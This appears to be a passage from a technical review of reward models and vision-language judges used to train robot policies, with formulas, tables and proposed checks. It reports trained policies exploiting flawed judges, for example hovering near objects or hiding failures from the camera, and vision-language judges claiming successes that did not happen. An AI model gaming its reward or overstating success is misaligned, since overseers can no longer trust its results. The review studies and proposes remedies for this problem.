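The researchers also tested the policies from the main experiment on a real Franka robot arm, without further training, using a cabinet with the same dimensions as the simulated one. The initial policy had wrong-object failures in 8.3% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer-trained policies and 10.0% for the policies trained on true completion. The two kinds of trained policy differed by 14.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0). Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% after Robometer training and to 20.0% after training on true completion, but 120 trials were too few to establish that either increase was real.

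### How a good AUROC hides the error

Robometer's AUROC on the initial drawer policy's attempts was .850 overall but only .539 for successes against wrong-object failures. The weighted average that connects the two figures can be written out exactly. Let $n_W$ be the number of wrong-object failures and $n_N$ the number of other failures. Then

$$A = \lambda A_W + (1-\lambda) A_N, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n_W}{n_W + n_N}$$

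where $A_W$ and $A_N$ are the AUROCs of successes against each type. The initial policy produced 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so $\lambda = 72/424 = .170$. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was .914, which gives

$$.170 \times .539 + .830 \times .914 = .850$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about .76. Luo and colleagues compare this with hidden stratification, the problem found in the chest-drain study.

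The ranking was worse for the second cabinet layout. The overall AUROC was .813 across nearly 21,000 attempts by the starting policy and the policies trained from it. But the AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was .372, so a wrong-object failure usually scored higher than a success. Thirteen of the 16 attempts with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures.

### Why success and failure rise together

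In the main drawer experiment, training increased both successes and wrong-object failures, because both scored much higher than the typical attempt. Training favoured successes, which scored slightly higher than wrong-object failures. The exponential formula given earlier for training with a penalty shows why scoring above the typical attempt matters.

As before, $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the initial probability of attempt $\tau$ and $r(\tau)$ is its score. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

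$$J(\pi) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\, r(\tau) \;-\; \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

where the second sum measures the distance from the initial policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula, written with the constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1, is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

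Taking logarithms gives $r(\tau) = \beta \log[\pi_\beta(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)] + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_\beta(\tau)}$$

The remaining sum is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy. Luo and colleagues call it a tilt of the initial policy. Adding up the probabilities of all attempts with outcome $c$ gives the new frequency of that outcome:

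$$p_\beta(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\big]}{\sum_k p_0(k)\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid k\big]}$$

Here $p_0(c)$ is the outcome's initial frequency, and the expectation is over the initial policy's attempts with that outcome.

The table applies this formula to the drawer results with $\beta = 0.5$. For simplicity, it gives every attempt the mean score for its outcome. The mean for other failures, about .18, follows from the overall mean of .32.

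| Outcome | Initial share | Mean score | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | .172 | .64 | 3.60 | .619 | .30 |
| Wrong-object failure | .141 | .61 | 3.39 | .478 | .23 |
| Other failure | .687 | .18 | 1.43 | .985 | .47 |

Both high-scoring outcomes grow by well over half, and other failures shrink from about 69% to 47%. After training, Luo and colleagues measured shares of about 27%, 25% and 48%. However, $\beta = 0.5$ is only illustrative, and the real scores varied widely within each outcome. The researchers' own calculation used the individual scores and set $\beta$ to match the increase in score over all eight runs. It predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, and the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. Some mismatch is expected, because the formula only reweights what the initial policy already does,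 whereas training can also produce new behaviour.

When $\beta$ is large, training is gentle and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The formula then reduces to

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right]$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the mean score for outcome $c$ and $\bar r$ the mean over all attempts. With the drawers, .61 is far above .32, so wrong-object failures grow even though successes score .64.

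Under strong training, the highest scores matter most. In further experiments, Luo and colleagues kept the robot's own network fixed and trained a small selector to choose which of 24 fixed noise patterns to give it. In one drawer run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts. Successes fell from 12 to 4, so the success rate would have revealed the problem in this case. A selector trained on true completion reached 54 successes, which shows that the robot could do the task.

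In the selector experiments, the increase in wrong-object failures was statistically clear in 11 of 29 settings. These included all five drawer settings with Robometer but none of the six settings with LIV, an older model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction.

### A prediction about stacking cubes

Luo and colleagues explained the drawer result only after seeing it, so they also made predictions for a new task. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red. Its starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half stacking the target and half stacking the decoy. As a result, the policy chose a cube largely by position, and swapping the two cubes usually changed which one it stacked.

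Robometer's scores were also affected by where in the camera image the robot had picked up the cube. The table gives the mean score for each pick-up position, for completed stacks with the near-red decoy.

| Cube stacked | From the upper position | From the lower position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | .55 | .73 |
| Near-red decoy | .52 | .67 |

Changing the position shifted the score by .15 to .18, while changing the cube shifted it by only .03 to .06. A decoy from the lower position therefore outscored the target from the upper one.

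In this task, a wrong-object stack mainly replaces a target stack, so the researchers compared the scores of those two outcomes instead of using the overall mean. Before training, they predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase only if the near-red decoy was always in the lower position. In that arrangement, Robometer training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. When the two cubes were swapped, Robometer training also eliminated them, and the success rate reached 88%.

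The third arrangement tested the explanation more demandingly. The target was in the upper position, and the decoy in the lower position was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave blue stacks from the lower position only .17. The researchers predicted that wrong-object stacks would decrease with both decoys, because the policy could not easily learn a different choice for each colour and the target's position scored higher when averaged over both. Applied to each decoy colour separately, the formula instead predicts more wrong-object stacks when the decoy is near-red. Training removed wrong-object stacks with both decoys, and the overall success rate reached 84%. The researchers' prediction depended on knowing how the policy chose a cube, which would be harder to establish for a policy that handles many tasks.

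### Whether this is a spurious cue

Luo and colleagues tested which parts of the instruction Robometer uses by rescoring 3,584 recorded drawer attempts with the same images but different instructions. The table gives the mean scores.

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | .679 | .619 |
| "Open the top drawer" | .747 | .602 |
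| "Open the bottom drawer" | .761 | .641 |
| "Pick up the cup" | .012 | .017 |

Robometer does use the instruction, since its scores drop sharply when the instruction describes a different kind of action. But the scores hardly depend on which drawer the instruction names. The order of the two columns should reverse for "open the top drawer", and it doesn't. RoboReward-8B has the same fault, giving 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one.

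Pulling out the upper drawer does not open the middle one, so the upper drawer's movement does not make the task succeed. It counts as a spurious cue only if drawer movement also correlated with success in the training data. That is plausible but unproven, because nobody has traced the scores back to Robometer's training recordings. If nearly every training video of an opening drawer showed the drawer named in the instruction, the opening of any drawer would have reliably predicted success.

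Robometer's reward depends on whether a drawer opens, which the task requires, but depends little on which drawer it is. This error differs from the colour shortcut that Hwang and colleagues found, where the cue was irrelevant to the task. It is still a shortcut, because the reward is correct only as long as the robot opens the right drawer.

The effect of position in the stacking task looks more like an ordinary spurious cue, since the instruction does not mention position. Its origin is also unknown. It could reflect a pattern in the training data, or some stacks may have been easier to see. Perception errors probably contributed to the confusion between the cubes, because the near-red decoy's colour was 90% of the way from blue to the target's red. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube, so it can reject a wrong object that looks clearly different. This may explain why it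 made no false positives in the bowl task but failed with drawers that differ mainly in location.

Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on hard negatives, which here are videos of the same action performed on another object in the scene. The survey by Liang and colleagues similarly concludes that a model can reject a wrong object only if its negative examples cover such cases or it can connect the words of the instruction to the right object. There is some evidence that examples of failure help. Tian and colleagues gave a vision-language judge videos of failed attempts with a score for each moment, and its accuracy rose by about 10% even on their hardest tasks. Those tasks involved using tools and pouring liquids, so the result does not show that this approach would fix wrong-object errors.

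### A check before training

The explanation depends only on the scores of the initial policy's attempts, so it can be turned into a check before training starts. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the initial policy on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make these failures more common.

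In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the overall mean. In the stacking task, the comparison is with the target stacks. The table shows all nine cases where the researchers applied the check, including two that used the repair described below.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Prediction | Wrong-object failures before and after |
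|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | .61 | .32 | increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | increase | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | .70 | .63 | increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second layout, Robometer | .70 | .34 | increase | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | .19 | .27 | no increase | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in lower position | .67 | .55 | increase | 20% → 69% |
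| Stacking, near-red decoy in upper position | .52 | .73 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy in lower position | about .45 | .67 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | .01 | .55 | no increase | 20% → 0% |

The check was right in all nine cases, if the small rise with the repaired drawer reward counts as no increase. Training on true completion produced a rise of the same size. The researchers made all the predictions before training except those for the two drawer experiments that used Robometer's success probability directly. The size of the gap did not indicate the size of the effect. The second drawer layout had the largest gap (.36), but wrong-object failures rose by only about 4 points.

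Checking a reward took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels automatically, and on a real robot a person can label a few hundred videos by hand. The same warning sign appeared with real camera images. When Luo and colleagues scored videos of the initial policy's 120 trials on the Franka arm, wrong-object failures averaged .59, compared with .10 for all trials.

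Someone still has to suspect and define wrong-object failures before the check can find them, just as a researcher has to name a cue before editing it out of an X-ray. The initial policy must also produce some of these failures, or there is nothing to score, but this condition is probably easy to meet. *InstructMove* (2026) analysed 18 failures of π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, on instructions to pick up a particular object. In 15 of them, the robot lifted a different object that shared an obvious feature with the right one, such as its colour or shape.

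### Putting the other objects back

If the check predicts wrong-object failures, training more gently only delays them, because they increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" also fails. Robometer scores successes even higher under the wrong instruction than under the right one, so the subtraction ranks them below wrong-object failures.

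Luo and colleagues also trained a success classifier for this one task, using 384 attempts labelled by the simulator. When they used it as the reward for the second cabinet layout, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score did not help further. But having to label hundreds of attempts for each new task removes much of the reason for using a general-purpose reward model.

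Their other remedy builds a counterfactual edit into the reward and needs no outcome labels. After each attempt, the program restores the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames that Robometer receives. It returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object as they were, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the same instruction. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position, so its movement can no longer raise the score.

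The edit lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures in the drawer task from .61 to .19, while the mean score of successes fell only from .64 to .61. Putting the new scores into the tilt formula, again with $\beta = 0.5$, gives about 32% successes and 11% wrong-object failures, compared with 30% and 23% for the original scores. In the training runs, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks to 69%, training on the edited frames eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

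To test whether rendering the frames a second time could by itself have changed the scores, Luo and colleagues rendered them again without moving any objects back. The problem remained, with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 attempts, compared with 26 before training. Therefore, moving the objects back removed the problem.

A simpler rule set the reward to zero whenever an object that the instruction did not name had moved by more than 1 mm. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successful drawer attempts, the robot had also nudged another drawer, so nearly all the successes lost their reward. After training with this rule, the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts. Re-rendering avoids this problem because it removes the credit for moving another object without penalising the robot for touching it. It therefore would not teach a robot to leave other objects alone. After training with re-rendering,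 the robot pulled the upper drawer further open somewhat more often than before, as it did after training on true completion.

The method requires a simulator that can restore its exact state, and a list of the objects named in each instruction. The list is easy to make for "open the middle drawer" but harder for "clear the table", which names none of the objects that have to move. A policy trained in simulation can later run on a real robot, as the Franka trials showed, but a robot that learns entirely from real camera images, like the one with the bowl, has no saved state to restore.

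The evidence also covers only two tasks, and the setup of both made wrong-object failures fairly likely. In one task the upper drawer was already partly open, and in the other the policy had practised stacking either cube. Luo and colleagues used small single-task policies, which let them repeat each training run. They did not test whether the effect is as large in a general-purpose policy that trains on many instructions at once, where the wrong drawer for one instruction is the right one for another.

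## Robots trained on the verdicts of vision-language models

Some vision-language judges write out their reasoning before they give a score, which makes their mistakes easier to classify. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, reviewed the failures of four such judges and attributed 15 to 21% of them to scenes that merely looked like success, the category closest to a spurious cue. GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini more often reported successes that had not happened, while the fourth judge, SOLE-R1, more often missed real progress.

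### Learning 40 tasks from scores alone

SOLE-R1 is a vision-language model with eight billion parameters, trained to supply a robot's only reward. At each step it receives the written goal, the first image, the latest images and its own previous estimate. It writes down what has changed and whether the change helps, then gives a progress score between −100 and 100. The reward is this score, limited to a fixed range and rescaled.

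The robot started with random movements and never received a demonstration, a true reward or a success label. Schroeder and colleagues tested this method on 40 tasks, such as opening a window or pressing a button, in four simulators and on a real arm. Policies trained on SOLE-R1's scores succeeded in at least half of their test episodes on 24 tasks. With GPT-5 as the judge, policies reached this level on seven tasks, and with Gemini on five. Reward models that give scores without written reasoning, including Robometer and RoboReward, produced policies that almost never succeeded outside one of the simulators.

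The test for success was lenient, since a robot that briefly lifted a cube and then dropped it still passed. The same rule applied to every judge, so it doesn't explain the gap. But SOLE-R1 received images from the robot's wrist camera as well as an outside camera, while GPT-5 and Gemini received only the current and previous images from the outside camera. The researchers chose this set-up because extra images had made the general models worse on ten simple tasks.

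### Perceived and true success

To find out why policies failed, the researchers compared the judge's opinion of each finished policy with what the policy had achieved. Let $\hat p_{i,t}$ be the progress the judge predicts at step $t$ of episode $i$, and $R_{i,t}$ the true reward. Over $N$ episodes,

$$\text{perceived} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_t \hat p_{i,t}, \qquad \text{true} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_t R_{i,t}$$

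If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy has learned behaviour that the judge overrates. If both are low, the judge correctly scored the behaviour as a failure, but its scores gave the policy too little guidance.

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Gemini model built for robotics, mostly failed in the first way, even though the prompt for the Gemini models asked for a conservative estimate when in doubt. SOLE-R1 mostly failed in the second way. The robot hovered near an object or tapped a handle repeatedly while its score stayed low.

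Perceived success uses the highest score in each episode, so it can look as if the policy has exploited the judge when the judge is merely noisy. Suppose a judge gives a high score by mistake to 5% of images, at random. In an episode of 20 steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, whatever the policy does. High perceived success therefore doesn't prove that training pushed the policy towards the judge's mistakes, and showing this requires following the score during training.

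### Sorting the errors

Schroeder and colleagues also watched recorded attempts and assigned each failure to one main cause.

| Main cause of the failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Object's state unclear from the camera's view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on goal-like appearance | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
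| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The number of failures behind each column is uncertain. The paper describes a review of 100 attempts across all methods, but these percentages can't come from 100 attempts split among four judges. With 25 attempts each, for example, every figure would be a multiple of 4%. Most likely, there were 100 attempts per judge. The differences in reliance on goal-like appearance (15 to 21%) could then easily be chance, but the gap in imagined successes between SOLE-R1 (9%) and the others (35 to 42%) would be too large to be easily explained by chance. The percentages are also shares of each judge's failures, so they don't show how often a judge makes a particular mistake.

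Goal-like appearance includes scenes such as a gripper close to a handle it hasn't pulled, or an object lined up with a container but not released into it. SOLE-R1 usually gave these scenes a moderate score and rarely marked the task complete. A moderate score can still reinforce the behaviour if it is above average.

The boundary between goal-like appearance and imagined success is blurred. The paper's examples of imagined success include a judge that mistakes closeness for a grasp, which would fit equally well under goal-like appearance. If every imagined success came from a misleading cue, spurious cues would account for 56 to 60% of the failures of the three general models and 24% of SOLE-R1's. If none did, the shares would be 18 to 21% and 15%. The table doesn't show where between these bounds the true shares lie, because nobody edited the suspected cue to see whether the score changed.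 The judge's written reasoning is only weak evidence, since it may not describe what determined the score.

### A nut that never reached the peg

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tracked predicted and true success while training a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model without extra training on robots, gave a reward of 1 or 0 at every step. In five training runs, the predicted reward rose steadily while true success stayed at zero.

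The judge's scores on three successful demonstrations explain much of this. The researchers cut each demonstration off at every possible point, so some clips ended before the nut was in place and others ended after. The judge accepted 5.3% of the unfinished clips and only 0.6% of the finished ones, which made it about nine times as likely to reward an unfinished task as a finished one. A policy trained on this judge therefore has more to gain from holding the nut than from placing it, even though the false positive rate is only about 5%.

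This case is clear evidence of reward hacking but weak evidence of a shortcut. The judge tended to report success while the robot was still picking up the nut. Lifting could be a spurious cue, because it accompanies nearly every successful attempt. But a judge that relied on lifting alone should have accepted the finished clips too, since the robot had lifted the nut in those. It rejected almost all of them, which suggests that it had trouble detecting a small grey ring on a peg in images of 224 by 224 pixels.

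### Rewriting the instruction

The researchers' remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge unchanged and rewrites its instruction before training begins. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, one labelled demonstration and a few clips that the judge got wrong. It proposes a new instruction, and the program keeps the proposal if it raises

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

on the demonstration clips. TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. One percentage point of false positives thus weighs as much as 100 points of missed successes. An instruction that rejects everything already scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search tends to get stuck on such instructions. The researchers therefore ran it ten times for each task, with 100 proposals per run, and kept the best result.

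| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Can into its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Nut onto a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Square nut onto a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

These figures come from the same clips that the search used, so new attempts will probably produce some false positives. The clips also came only from successful demonstrations, so none showed a dropped object or a failure involving the wrong object.

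A judge that misses many successes can still be useful for training. If it accepts one success in 15 and no failures, the policy is rewarded only for succeeding, although it learns slowly. Policies trained with the new instructions had success rates up to 40% higher than those trained with the original ones on one set of simulated tasks. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate was about 20% higher and matched that of a policy trained with a hand-written success test.

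Some of the new instructions introduced cues of their own. The instruction for pushing a mug under a coffee machine made success depend on a small green dot near the spout. One instruction for closing a box also mentioned a green dot, and another required the box to be off the table. The dot is probably the simulator's marker for the target position, and a real kitchen would not have one. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that the method could overfit if the scene changes after they collect the demonstrations.

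Rewording the task while keeping the video fixed is a non-visual counterpart of editing an image. If the verdict changes although the meaning hasn't, the judge depends on something irrelevant. Demo2Reward's results are not a clean test of this, because the new instructions also add criteria, but they show how much one judge's verdict on the same video can depend on wording. With the can, changing only the instruction reduced false positives from 26.1% to zero. When the researchers generated two further instructions for each of two tasks, the wordings differed considerably but the trained policies reached similar success rates.

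### Making failures out of successful videos

Rewriting instructions does not change the judge's training. *RoboReward* changes the training data by making failure examples from successful videos in two ways.

The first method keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it was to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans instructions for which the video would deserve each grade from 1 to 4, a small language model writes them, and GPT-5 mini checks the results. The second method keeps the instruction and cuts the video off early. The developers added real successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people at several laboratories test robot policies and grade the attempts.

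Changing the instruction gives the same images both high and low grades, which rules out shortcuts based on the scene alone. Each method could still introduce a new cue. A video that stops early never shows the arm moving away, so the judge could learn to treat a retreating arm as a sign of success. The instructions paired with failures come from a language model, so the judge could learn to recognise the model's style. The developers prompted the model to match the style of the original instruction, but reported no test in which the judge graded the instruction without the video.

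The evaluation covered 22 models and 2,831 videos that a person had checked. Each model's error was the average distance between its predicted grades and the correct ones. RoboReward-8B had the lowest error at 0.665, ahead of GPT-5 mini (0.691), GPT-5 (0.811) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.851). GPT-5 mini may have ranked high partly because it helped make the labels. On the RoboArena videos, which people graded, its error was 0.862, slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B's 0.847.

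A further experiment, with the smaller RoboReward-4B, separates the effects of the training data.

| Training data | Error on all test sets | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successful demonstrations and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, with changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, with changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

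Adding successful demonstrations without matching failures made the judge worse than the original model on the full test. Those demonstrations all had the top grade, so the judge probably learned to give high grades too readily. Adding artificial failures fixed this but did not reduce the error on RoboArena. All three trained versions had already learned from RoboArena's real failures, which may have left little to gain. The lack of improvement is also consistent with the judge having partly learned to recognise how the artificial failures were produced.

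On a real robot arm, policies trained on RoboReward-8B's grades came much closer to the success rate of policies trained on a person's verdicts than policies trained with Gemini Robotics-ER did. Each rate is based on 20 trials.

| Reward used for training | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person's verdict | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
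| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The developers describe three of Gemini's errors from these tasks. It gave a 5 to an attempt in which the gripper fell beside the handle and the drawer stayed closed, and a 2 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave a 5 when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. When the developers asked Gemini to describe the first video, it correctly named the objects on the table but reported that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. *RoboReward* suggests that the model fills in the usual course of events from partial evidence, which would make the approach to the handle a cue for success. This doesn't explain the low score for the drawer that opened. Gemini's description of that video stopped just before the grasp, and missing a late event is closer to a perception error.

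### Whether missing failures cause the over-scoring

Tian and colleagues argue that robot reward models give scores that are too high because they were trained on too few real failures. They tested GPT-5 as a judge and two specialised models, ReWiND and Robo-Dopamine, on 723 tasks from RoboArena, with two to six attempts per task. For every pair of attempts that people had graded differently, they checked whether each model ranked the two in the same order as people did. The models' rankings matched people's on 72 to 77% of pairs for pick-and-place tasks, but on only 52 to 62% for tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would match on 50%.

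These figures measure how well a model ranks attempts, not whether its scores are too high. A model that added 20 points to every attempt would still rank them perfectly. The direct evidence of over-scoring consists of examples. In one, the robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl, and all three models kept raising their scores as the lid struck the bowl.

The ranking test may also have introduced errors, because it added up a model's scores over the whole video. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 steps in one video, and in another it fails after hovering near the goal for 30 steps, with a score of 60 at each. The failure totals 1,800, while the success totals only 1,000 even with the maximum score of 100 at every step. If the videos differed in length, some of the ranking mistakes could come from adding up the scores.

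The decline from simple to difficult tasks does not isolate the cause either. Tasks with tools are also harder to see, because they involve smaller movements and more contact. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these attempts well without sensing force or touch. But RoboArena's evaluators run the trials themselves and so probably see the robot directly, whereas a reward model has only the camera images, which often give incomplete evidence.

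A second experiment added information about failures to GPT-5's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of failures raised accuracy by about 8% on the simpler tasks, but the gain reported above for the hardest tasks also required a score for each moment. To produce these scores, the researchers asked GPT-5 to score a pair of attempts ten times and kept an answer that agreed with the person's preference. The examples therefore also conveyed what people cared about in that task. The researchers did not test an equal number of successful examples, which might have helped for the same reason.

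Experiments that retrain a model, such as those behind the RoboReward-4B results and one by Schroeder and colleagues, provide stronger evidence. Part of SOLE-R1's training data came from simulated demonstrations into which Schroeder and colleagues had inserted random movements, so that the robot missed, dropped or knocked over objects. When they trained the model on expert videos alone, policies exploited the judge much more often. The policies learned to hover near the object, line it up with its target or hide the failure from the camera. The expert-only data still included videos with stretches played backwards, so reversed footage was not an adequate substitute for failed attempts.

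Having too few failed attempts in the training data is evidently one cause of over-scoring, but not the only one. Exploitation also increased when the researchers kept the failed attempts and removed the general training in spatial reasoning and in comparing images over time. That version of SOLE-R1 was more sensitive to the camera's position and the appearance of the scene. Removing the written reasoning instead made the scores flatter and noisier, so more policies failed for lack of guidance.

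### Judges that recognise success without robot training

If judges needed many robot failures to recognise success, a model without any robot training should do badly. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, found otherwise. They don't ask the model to write a score. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task, and the reward at time $t$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model would answer "True":

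$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid o_{1:t},\, c)$$

where $o_{1:t}$ is the video so far and $c$ the prompt with the task. To detect success, they combine several such probabilities into one score for the attempt. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the model, this score had an AUROC of 0.965 on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, compared with 0.930 for Robometer's trained success detector. Some of what looks like poor judgement in these models may therefore come from asking them for a number.

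All 279 attempts came from one family of robot arms, and none came from a policy that had trained on the score. The lack of trained policies matters more, because a few failures with very high scores barely lower the AUROC. If four of the 129 failures scored above every success and the other 125 scored below every success, the AUROC would still be 0.969. A policy that could reproduce those four failures would get higher rewards that way than by succeeding.

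Chen and colleagues used the score only to weight each part of 50 recorded demonstrations per task when training a policy. This improved on ordinary imitation in all six tasks they tried on a real arm. In picking up a cube, the result rose from 7 to 10 out of 10. Copying demonstrations gives a policy little opportunity to find errors in the score. When Schroeder and colleagues used TOPReward as the only reward for a robot starting from random movements, the robot almost never learned the task. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and mostly in simulation, so this result shouldn't count heavily against TOPReward.

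TOPReward responds to the task description. For the same videos, the average reward was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with one from another task, which means the probability of "True" was about 29 times lower with the wrong instruction. But this test, like the one with Robometer's mismatched videos, is easier than telling two drawers apart.

Wrapping the same question in the models' chat template can also make the scores substantially worse, as can choosing a different answer word. The template changes neither the images nor the meaning, so its effect is cleaner evidence of sensitivity to wording than the effect of Demo2Reward's instructions. Gemini's interface imposes a chat format, which Chen and colleagues suggest is partly why the method worked less well with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

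*RoboJev* tests the opposite approach, training a larger judge on 52,598 attempts that include many real failures. The judge's AUROC was 0.993 on 268 new attempts by a type of robot well represented in its training, up from 0.979 before this training. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots it had not trained on, its AUROC was 0.890, and the model it started from did at least as well, with 0.900. The extra failures helped on the familiar robot but had no measurable benefit elsewhere, which is evidence that not every large collection of failures will produce a generally reliable judge. When the judge saw only the last image of each attempt, its AUROC in the unfamiliar laboratories fell to 0.776, so it uses the course of events as well as the final scene.

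Newer general models also detect success well. GPT-6 Astra, given just four images per attempt, averaged 93.3% accuracy over successes and failures on the 268 attempts. The policies in Schroeder and colleagues' experiments exploited older judges, and neither their study nor *RoboJev* trained a policy on the newer model's verdicts.

Test sets also tend to leave out the hardest cases. For a third test, RoboJev's developer labelled 200 videos shared by robot hobbyists and researchers, and found that 65 did not clearly show whether the attempt had succeeded. RoboJev's 93.3% accuracy on this test covers only the other 135. But a policy in training can produce unclear images by moving its gripper in front of the object, as the policies trained on the expert-only version of SOLE-R1 did.

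## Editing robot video to test and train a reward model

Researchers can edit robot video much as they edit X-rays, by changing one feature and comparing the reward model's scores. Some of the earliest work used the edits for training. *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience* (2023) took 22,764 recorded attempts at putting objects into drawers, added clutter with an image generator, and retrained a success classifier on the results. The classifier became more reliable on difficult scenes unlike its original training data, and adding more edited copies improved it further. None of these edits changed the outcome of an attempt, and a full test also needs edits that do.

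### Changing the cue and the outcome separately

Suppose a video shows a robot putting a cup on a plate in front of a blue wall. One edit makes the wall grey and leaves the cup where it is, so the score should stay the same. Another edit moves the cup off the plate and leaves the wall blue, so the score should fall. A fourth version has both changes. The scores in this table are invented.

| What the model responds to | On plate, blue wall (original) | On plate, grey wall | Off plate, blue wall | Off plate, grey wall |
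|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup's position | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nothing in the video | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The wall | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Any trace of editing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cup and wall equally | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The model that ignores the video passes the first half of the test perfectly because its score never changes, so stability alone is no evidence of a good reward model. The model that responds only to the wall fails both halves, because its score changes when it should stay the same and doesn't change when it should. Comparing only the first and last columns would not distinguish the cup model from the wall model.

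Most real models probably resemble the bottom row more than any of the pure cases. For these models, the useful result is how much the score changes with the outcome compared with how much it changes with the cue. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) similarly requires a robot policy's actions to stay about the same when the table's texture changes, but to change when the target object moves.

The second half of the test doesn't always require an image generator. *RoboReward* keeps the video and changes the instruction, so that a successful attempt becomes an example of failure. But this method can't show a failure that isn't in the original video, such as a cup slipping out of the gripper.

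### Eight kinds of edit in Robo-Dopamine 2.0

In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a progress model on both kinds of edit. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, a general image editor, to alter frames from successful attempts in simulators and on real robots.

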